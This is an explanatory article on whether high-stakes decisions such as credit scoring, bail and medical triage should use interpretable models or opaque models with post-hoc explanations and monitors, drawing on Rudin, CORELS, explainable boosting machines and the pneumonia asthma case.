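# External monitors and explanations versus inherently interpretable models in high-stakes AI

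## Two ways to make an automated decision checkable

Banks, hospitals, courts and software companies let statistical models decide, or help to decide, who gets a loan, a treatment, bail or access to a computer system. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a program derives its prediction rule from past cases instead of getting it from a programmer. The rule can be so complicated that not even its developers can follow how it gets from a person's data to an answer. To make such decisions checkable, an organisation can keep the complicated model and add separate software that describes its outputs or raises an alarm when something looks wrong, or it can build a model that people can read. Computer scientists, doctors, lenders and regulators disagree about which option suits high-stakes decisions.

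### A refused loan

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that sells credit scores. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) records the facts. The woman, called OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were false. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023) and described in general terms how it calculated scores. It would not disclose which items went into the calculation or how they were weighted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

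To check whether the refusal was right, OQ can look for errors in her data, but she cannot tell which errors would matter. The lender can compare scores with repayments across all its customers, but it did not produce her score and cannot explain it. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020 because nobody had established a breach of the German rules on scoring, which require, among other things, a scientifically recognised statistical method and demonstrably relevant data. The court in Wiesbaden that heard her appeal was concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company, which had the information, would owe her no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision where the lender draws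 strongly on it.

The CJEU addressed what counts as an explanation in a later case, in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), disclosing a complex formula, or every step of the calculation, does not meet that standard. So receiving the whole formula might not have helped OQ much, because she could still have been unable to follow it.

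### Opaque models, interpretable models and wrappers

An *opaque model*, or black box, is a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates the two because they have different consequences. Outsiders know which variables go into a complicated public model, but they may be unable even to run test cases on a secret one, however simple its formula. Rudin adds that secrecy also encourages complication, because outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model.

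An *inherently interpretable model* is one that its designers constrain, during design or training, so that people can read some or all of how it reaches an output. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as a minimisation. From a family of candidate models *f*, training picks the one with the lowest value of

average error of *f* on the training cases + C × penalty(*f*)

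where the penalty grows as the model gets harder to read, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for readability. If the penalty counts the rules in a model and C is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Designers can also impose hard limits. What makes a model readable differs by field: a short list of rules may suit a loan decision and makes no sense for a photograph.

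SCHUFA now provides an example with the score it introduced on 17 March 2026, which replaced about 250 data points with twelve criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA says that a person earns points on each criterion, that the points add up to a total between 100 and 999, and that consumers and companies see the same number. A person with no payment disruptions gets 264 points for that criterion, according to PwC Legal. With such a score, OQ could find the criterion on which she lost points and check the entry behind it. She still could not check the lender's whole decision, because a bank also uses other data.

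People can understand a score and still reject it. vzbv (2026), the German federation of consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose ratings had dropped under the new system although, by their account, their finances had not changed. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. These complaints fit Rudin and colleagues' principle that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that they may decide not to.

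The other option is a *wrapper*, any separate layer that an organisation puts around an opaque model. An *explanation layer* is a second procedure that describes why the finished model gave an output. Its result is called a post-hoc explanation. It might list the inputs that counted most, or show a refused applicant what change would have led to approval. A *monitoring layer*, or monitor, is a second system that tracks a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internals and raises an alarm or blocks an action. In lending, it might hold back an application unlike any in the training data, or alert staff when defaults start to exceed the model's predictions.

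Applicants, operators and auditors get different things from each design:

| | Applicant | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The actual reason for a refusal, and often a way to recalculate it | A model that staff can inspect and correct | The rule itself, if the owner discloses it |
| Explanation layer | A stated reason, which may or may not match the calculation | Clues for finding faults | An account of the model that needs its own test |
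| Monitoring layer | Usually no reason, perhaps a second look by a person | Early warning | A record of alarms and error rates |

### Explaining and monitoring

An explanation layer gives reasons for a model's individual outputs, while a monitor checks whether something is going wrong. A lender that compares predicted with actual defaults every month may discover that its model is out of date without knowing which variable is responsible. An explanation layer will give a reason for refusing a loan whether or not the refusal was correct.

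A monitor only has to sort cases, so people can judge it by counting how many it sorts correctly. In an invented example, a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, 100 of them because the score drew on another person's records. Its monitor flags 80 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 proper refusals. *Recall* is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 80 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 5 per cent. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real problems, here 80 out of 575, or about 14 per cent. Although the recall and false positive rate look good, staff who review the flags will find nothing wrong in about six cases out of seven, because real problems are so rare here that even a small share of the harmless cases outnumbers them.

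These figures shift when the operator makes the monitor more or less sensitive. Another measure, *AUC*, does not depend on that setting. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers use it for credit models as well as for monitors. The choice of test cases affects AUC. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the sample included many obvious cases.

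### Faithfulness

With an explanation, the worry is different: it may not be true of the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into two testable conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the developer Guide Labs.

*Agreement* means the explanation predicts the effect of a change. Suppose an explanation attributes 40 points of OQ's shortfall to a missed payment. A tester removes the missed payment and runs the model again. If the score rises by 40 points, within a tolerance the tester chose beforehand, the explanation passes. If the score barely moves, the explanation fails, even if it sounded plausible.

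*Validity* requires the change to produce the kind of input that the model's training covered. It is not obvious what counts as removing a missed payment. If the tester blanks out the field and the training data had no blanks there, the model is extrapolating to an unfamiliar kind of input, and its new output reveals little about how the missed payment affected the original one.

Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to diagnose the common ways of explaining a finished model. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activations, can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, so it falls short on agreement. Methods that measure a model's sensitivity to tiny changes also fall short on agreement when the user wants to know the effect of a large change. Methods that replace inputs with blanks or random values tend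 to fail on validity. The *chain of thought*, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, may give a plausible reason that had no part in producing the answer. Madsen and colleagues accept that any of these methods can succeed in a particular case, but object that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. Guide Labs builds models that are supposed to provide this guarantee, so it has an interest in the diagnosis being accepted.

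Faithfulness in this sense always depends on which changes are considered and how much error is tolerated. An explanation may be faithful for changes in missed payments but useless for a change of address. A probe that fails as an explanation can still be a good monitor, because a monitor only has to raise an alarm in the right cases.

### Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes

Rudin's paper argues that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Complex methods like deep neural networks often have no significant advantage over simple ones like logistic regression when the data are properly prepared and consist of meaningful variables, such as income or past defaults. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms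 differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results to find and correct faults in the data.

Rudin also offers a theory of why accurate, readable models might exist in many fields. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Limited data is often not enough to identify a single best model, so the set may be large and varied, and such a set probably contains a readable model. The theory does not prove that one exists for any particular problem.

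The next premise is that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model in readable form and could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell when. An explanation can also match the model's outputs closely but misrepresent how the model produces them. Criminal record and age correlate with race in the American data Rudin discusses, so a rule based on race could closely match a model that predicts rearrest from record and age alone. Anyone who took the rule as an explanation would wrongly believe that the model used race.

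This premise counts most against explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement about one applicant, such as that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt, can be exactly true of a black box, and anyone with access can check it by changing the debt figure and running the model again. Rudin's separate objection to such statements is that several changes would usually have been enough, and the applicant needs to hear the one that is easiest for her. Saving more is easiest for some people, and finding a better-paid job is easiest for others. The lender does not know which is easiest for a given applicant, and she may find out only by trying.

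The remaining, practical premise is that a flawed black box is hard to troubleshoot, and an explanation layer adds a second model that may have its own flaws. Rudin and colleagues observe that when the two models don't match, it can be difficult to tell which is wrong. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1 per cent of them, roughly 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

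Rudin suggests a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on sellers, and selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists might count as false advertising. A weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. To do so, the organisation would have to try those methods, and others could then judge whether any extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

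The stronger rule sacrifices no accuracy, since it applies only when an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box. It would cost companies money, though, because a firm can hardly charge for each prediction when anyone can copy the formula. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead, and concedes that an overly broad rule could reduce industry's involvement in work that might benefit society. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary in advertising, or where a person can check and correct the result, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.

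### The case for accuracy and validation

People who would keep opaque models begin with the harm that errors do to the people affected. If a programme screened a million people, 10,000 of whom had the disease, a readable model with 90 per cent recall would miss 200 more patients than an opaque one with 92 per cent. Being able to read the model would not help those patients. In lending, a less accurate score means more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid.

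Doctors already accept treatments based on their results. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without a settled explanation of why it works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) argues that doctors can assess the development and testing of a black box much as they assess a treatment trial. A doctor who suspects that a patient differs from the people in the training data can compare the two if the data are openly documented, without needing an explanation of the individual output.

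Testing before deployment cannot cover every later change in patients, borrowers or equipment, so models also need monitoring while in use. An operator can catch failures and withdraw a model, even if nobody understands how it works, by restricting it to tasks on which it has passed its tests, tracking its errors and sending unusual cases to a person. If validation and monitoring together keep errors low, any loss of accuracy from also requiring a readable model needs to be justified.

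This argument is often framed as a choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. Rudin and colleagues reply that an interpretable robot surgeon would remove the need to choose, and they see no reason why it should be worse than the opaque one. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) dispute the choice between validation and explanation. They argue that tools should be thoroughly tested in any case, and that whether a tool also needs explaining depends on its use. According to *To explain or not to explain*, a 2022 study of decision support for clinicians and emergency dispatchers, there would be no valid argument against explaining a black box if sound, well-validated and easily understood explanations were available. The difficulties with faithfulness make that condition hard to meet.

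*Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, grants that it is often wrong to refuse a useful sepsis predictor merely because it is opaque. But it warns that black boxes "fail silently", for instance when a hospital uses one on a population unlike the one in its training data. A monitor is meant to detect such failures. The case for using one depends largely on whether it would catch a failure that nobody had in mind when they set it up, and whether someone reading an interpretable model would have noticed the fault sooner.

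## Models that people can read in full

Whether anyone notices a fault by reading a model depends on the model's form. For tabular data, where each case is a row of named facts such as age or number of convictions, designers mostly use points that are added up, short lists of if-then rules, or sets of curves.

### Points that add up to a risk

A scoring system adds or subtracts points for each of a few facts about a person, and the total corresponds to a risk. People wrote such systems by hand long before machine learning. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* mentions one from 1928 that predicted a higher risk of parole violation for anyone who was a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Anyone could see these flaws by reading the model.

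Doctors have developed hundreds of scoring systems, but choosing good points by hand is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables. RiskSLIM, the algorithm in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), does this work automatically. It looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that give the lowest value of

average loss on the training cases + λ × number of facts that carry points

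The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for a longer table. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its weights would be quicker, but the rounded models tend to be inaccurate. RiskSLIM considers only whole-number weights from the start, which makes the search much harder, though it still takes only minutes with a moderate number of variables. Researchers have used it to build a screening questionnaire for adult ADHD and a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care.

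*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) applied RiskSLIM to data from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The resulting table has two lines:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |

A formula turns the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total + *c*))

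Training sets the constant *c*. If it were −1, an invented value, a person with no points would have a risk of 27 per cent, one point would mean 50 per cent, and two points 73 per cent. A judge could look this up in seconds. But the table is coarse because it allows only three risks. Someone whose only point is for age would drop from 50 to 27 per cent on turning 32.

### Rule lists and the CORELS search

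A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first condition that fits a person decides the prediction. Older algorithms usually built such lists greedily, taking whichever rule looked best at each step, so nobody knew how far the result was from the best possible list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best list and proves that it is the best. Rudin is one of its developers. CORELS minimises

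share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

In their main experiments on the Broward County data, the researchers set λ to 0.005, or half a percentage point of error per rule. They gave CORELS about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion of five, too many to test one by one.

CORELS starts from an empty list and adds one rule at a time. If an early rule misclassifies a person, later rules can't correct the error because they are never applied to that person. Every list that begins with the same rules therefore has a total of at least the unfinished list's error rate plus its length penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per rule, and the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5 per cent of cases, for a total of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. An unfinished list of two rules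 that already misclassifies 34.5 per cent has a total of at least 0.355, so CORELS can discard it and the millions of lists that begin with it. It also discards any rule that classifies fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, since such a rule can't reduce the error rate by as much as its penalty. When several lists use the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the most accurate order.

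Once no unfinished lists remain, the best list found so far is optimal. CORELS spends most of its time proving that the list is optimal, not finding it. On data about police stops in New York, with λ at 0.01, it found the best list in about 0.008 seconds but needed about 70 seconds to rule out all the others. With λ lowered to 0.0025, which allows longer lists, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

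The proof only covers the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. When the researchers trained CORELS on ten overlapping portions of the Florida data, about seven runs gave three rules and the other three gave a fourth. One published version has these rules:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
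- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

That is the entire model. COMPAS, the proprietary court score, looks very different:

| | CORELS | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 factors |
| Formula | The rules above | Trade secret |
| Output | Yes or no | Score from 1 to 10 |
| Average accuracy in Broward County | 66.5% | 66.0% |
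| Price | Free | Software licence |

The accuracy figures come from 6,907 people, and the half-point gap is well within the variation between test samples. Angelino and colleagues counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a "yes", which ignores COMPAS's finer distinctions. Neither model is very accurate. About 46 per cent of these people faced a new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right 54 per cent of the time. The comparison is good evidence that the extra COMPAS questions added no accuracy here, but it doesn't justify using the three rules to keep someone in jail.

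The extra questions also create more chances for mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of answers and mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms (1 − 0.99^130) contain at least one mistake, against about 3 per cent of forms with three inputs (1 − 0.99^3). Many of these mistakes would hardly change the score. But Angelino and colleagues note that courts have also made mistakes with a short public model, miscalculating the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal trials.

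Readers can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three rules also leave it out, but a judge who reads them will notice and can allow for it.

### Additive models

Points and rules cut age into bands. An *additive model* can give age a whole curve instead, and it does the same for every other input:

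g(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Here E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes", and *b*₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one input. Each *f*ⱼₖ covers a pair of inputs whose effects depend on each other, and people can view it as a heat map. The function *g* converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For probabilities this is usually the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A risk of 10 per cent is about −2.2 on this scale, and a contribution of +1 raises it to −1.2, or 23 per cent. The same contribution raises a risk of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

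Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s, traditionally with smooth curves that can miss sudden changes. The *explainable boosting machine* builds the curves from decision trees instead. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it as free software from Microsoft in *InterpretML*. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The program first sorts the values of each input into bins with about the same number of cases. It then takes one input, say age, and fits a shallow tree, which might only separate patients over 66 from younger ones. If the model so far underestimates the risk of the older group, the program raises that part of the age curve by a small fraction of the gap, typically 1 per cent. It then recalculates the remaining errors and fits a tree to them using only the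 next input. After the last input it returns to age, and it repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

Ordinary boosting also adds up many small trees, but each tree can combine whichever inputs help most, so nobody can separate their effects afterwards. Here every tree uses a single input, and the training steps are so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. All the trees for one input, such as age, add up to one curve, so the finished model is a set of lookup tables.

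The program then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they would explain and adds the best ones. To make the curves more stable, it repeats the fitting on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results. The spread among those results provides error bars.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the strange rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

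Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors thought this rule probably reflected a true pattern. Since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma at once, often to intensive care. These patients probably also noticed breathing problems earlier and went for help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

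The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with it. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received faster care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing its weight for asthma.

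About two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The graph for asthma showed it lowering the predicted risk, so the old problem was immediately visible. An expert can set this graph to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other graphs. Caruana advises against deleting the asthma variable from the data, because other inputs that go with asthma, such as wheezing, could then take over part of the pattern, and nobody would see where it came from.

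The graphs also showed a lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed these patterns because the rule-based system had no rules about them. This is the strongest argument for reading a whole model, because knowing about the asthma problem hadn't led anyone to the similar problems in the same data.

The readable models were also the most accurate in the comparison that Caruana and colleagues ran on 4,352 test patients:

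| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.857 |

The differences are small, and an AUC could not have exposed the asthma problem anyway. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model gained accuracy by predicting that people with asthma would survive. Correcting the graph could lower the AUC a little. Nobody can tell from the data how likely a patient with asthma would be to die without intensive care, so whoever redraws the graph has to rely on medical judgement. Caruana points out that an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under current treatment should keep the original graph.

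### Curves, proxies and too many terms

The curves of an additive model show exactly what the model calculates, but they can mislead people about the world. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, very different curves can give the same predictions. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal, then 2*x*₁, 2*x*₂ and 5*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ always give the same result, yet a reader of the last formula will think that *x*₂ lowers the outcome. The explainable boosting machine tends to share the effect between such inputs because its training updates their curves in turn. This avoids the most extreme curves, but the split still comes from the training method.

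Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change the curves for the other inputs. Their pneumonia model shows a small jump in risk at age 67, which could reflect retirement and a change of insurance, a correlation with something else, or chance. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses explainable boosting machines, likewise cautions that experts may be unable to justify what a transparent model shows.

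Designers can rule out some implausible curves in advance. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) replaces the trees with a small neural network for each input or pair of inputs. The model limits the number of terms and keeps the curves smooth, and designers can force a curve to only rise or only fall. Such a constraint would have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, but only if the designers had thought to apply it to asthma beforehand.

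It is easy to check whether a readable model uses race, but other inputs can act as proxies for it. Angelino and colleagues at first included race among the possible conditions, and none of the best lists used it. Like COMPAS, the lists still wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black people than for white people. Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6, so rules about age and prior offences affected them more. A reader can work out which rules are responsible, but measuring the gap requires comparing error rates between groups, which is equally possible with a black box.

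Removing a sensitive input or reducing its influence may therefore achieve less than it appears to. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained explainable boosting machines to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then retuned the models, penalizing settings that predicted high incomes at different rates for men and women. Sex dropped from the fourth most important input to the tenth, while the AUC stayed at about 0.93. The lower rank alone doesn't establish that the predictions became more equal, because the data also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, which a model could use in place of sex.

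A model can also be too large for people to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 inputs and had 4,456 terms, and its AUC of 0.783 was practically the same as that of boosted trees. Nobody could study every graph, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much they contributed to one patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93 per cent, the two largest contributions came from 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. Such a list is useful to a doctor, and its numbers are exact, unlike those in most post-hoc explanations. But it covers only one patient at a time, and a problem like the asthma one could go unnoticed among thousands of unread graphs. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle at most about nine items at once. The pneumonia model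 has 56 terms, which is already more than that, but people can go through its graphs one by one.

### Experiments with clear and hidden models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether people make better decisions when they can see inside a model. The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York City with the help of a simple model. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only its prediction. The versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the flats, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

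The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without any model. The others practised on ten flats and then saw twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed the model's prediction, learned the actual prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed their model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model followed theirs, although following it would have made them more accurate.

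The last two flats tested whether participants would correct the model when its price was too high. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless. One flat, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two surplus bathrooms added $700,000. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who could not. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights also made larger errors on this flat, and every group with a model did worse on it than the group without one.

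A repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the American average gave much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout of the flats. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People with the clear model again did worse when they saw no warning, but the warning left no significant difference between the clear and the hidden model.

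The participants were members of the public pricing flats with a linear model, and doctors or loan officers who use the same tool every day may behave differently. Still, the results count against the assumption that showing people how a model works will help them catch its mistakes. A separate warning about unusual cases, the kind a monitor would give, did help. But the researchers already knew which flats were unusual, because they had read the model, seen its large weight on bathrooms, and designed those flats around it. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

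## How much accuracy interpretable models give up on tabular data

On the pneumonia data, an additive model was slightly more accurate than boosted trees, but one dataset isn't enough to show how readable and opaque models compare in general. Later studies have each compared them on dozens of datasets. The averages combine tasks where readable models lose almost no accuracy with tasks where they lose a lot, so the results for individual datasets matter more than the overall ranking.

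### Comparisons on many datasets

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin.

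Additive models have since narrowed the gap. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search widely for good settings and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. That conclusion still allows for additive models doing worse on some datasets.

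TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched with 16 models, includes such datasets. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies by hand and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables that were originally images. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random configurations, and also combined several tuned versions into an ensemble. The 16 models included the explainable boosting machine, the additive model that builds its curves from small trees.

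TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. The explainable boosting machine scored 1292 and the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, scored 1569, so RealMLP should win about 83 per cent of the time. But Elo counts only wins and ignores their size. The AUCs show how much accuracy is at stake:

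| Task | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaying a home equity credit line | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Serious payment trouble (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
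| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.776 |
| Driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

The last column slightly overstates how well opaque models perform, because it uses whichever one scored best on each task. Even so, the additive model is only 0.002 to 0.004 behind on the three lending datasets, while logistic regression is 0.015 to 0.043 behind. A lender that still uses logistic regression could therefore get most of the improvement opaque models offer by switching to an additive model, which is still readable.

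The scores in the middle column come from ensembles of several additive models, which are harder to read than a single one. Ensembling makes little difference on the lending data, where the tuned model scored 0.799, 0.865 and 0.783 without it.

The coupon and software data are different. An additive model can represent the effects of single inputs and pairs, but some outcomes depend on three or more inputs together. Suppose a driver accepts a coupon exactly when an odd number of three yes-or-no facts are true, and all combinations are equally common. No single fact or pair of facts would help predict the outcome, so training would find no useful curve or heat map, while a deeper tree could learn the rule perfectly. Real data are rarely this extreme, but whether a driver wants a coupon plausibly depends on the combination of the offer, the time, the destination and who else is in the car.

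Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model someone chooses. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would perform best. A lender or hospital would have to try several methods on its own data before it could say how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

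### Foundation models for tables

A *tabular foundation model*, such as the early and well-known TabPFN, is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of other tables. The user gives it the past cases and a new one, and it predicts the new outcome without further training. Its predictions are especially hard to follow because it never produces a rule for the task that someone could inspect.

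In the original TabArena comparison, TabPFN's second version could handle at most 10,000 training cases and 500 inputs. As late as December 2025, according to mindfulmodeler, in *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, sensible advice would have been to use such models only for very small datasets. They have improved quickly since then. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings of 99 methods on the same 51 datasets in October 2026:

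| Method | Elo | Average distance from the best |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1859 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

The last column shows the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would cut a model's error. In 2025, this was 14.4 per cent for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, and 7.6 per cent for CatBoost, which uses boosted trees. Both types of model have fallen further behind the best methods, and the gap has grown more for boosted trees. An organisation that chose boosted trees over additive models for their accuracy would now have the same reason to replace its boosted trees.

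These percentages can exaggerate the practical difference. For AUC, TabArena defines the error as 1 − AUC. Raising AUC from 0.986 to 0.995 on the airline data cuts the error by 64 per cent, while raising it from 0.799 to 0.801 on the home equity data cuts it by 1 per cent. A lender therefore can't use averages over all 51 datasets to estimate how much a new foundation model would help. In the 2025 results for credit card default, the foundation model TabICL was among the best with an AUC of 0.788, only 0.004 above the additive model.

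The ranking also changes fast. In September 2026, *TabFM* (2026) put its model first among foundation models with default settings. In the October standings, five others were ahead of it. Developers have a commercial interest in these results, and one of TabArena's founders is affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. But the data and code are public, so outsiders can rerun the tests.

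### Insurance pricing

Insurers traditionally set premiums with generalised linear models, an extension of linear regression that actuaries can explain to regulators and customers. Laub and colleagues developed an additive neural network as a more accurate alternative. Their definition of an interpretable pricing model requires, among other things, that people can see exactly how each input and interaction changes the result, but not that they understand the network's individual weights. In most cases, the network predicted better than traditional actuarial models and opaque machine learning on artificial and real insurance data.

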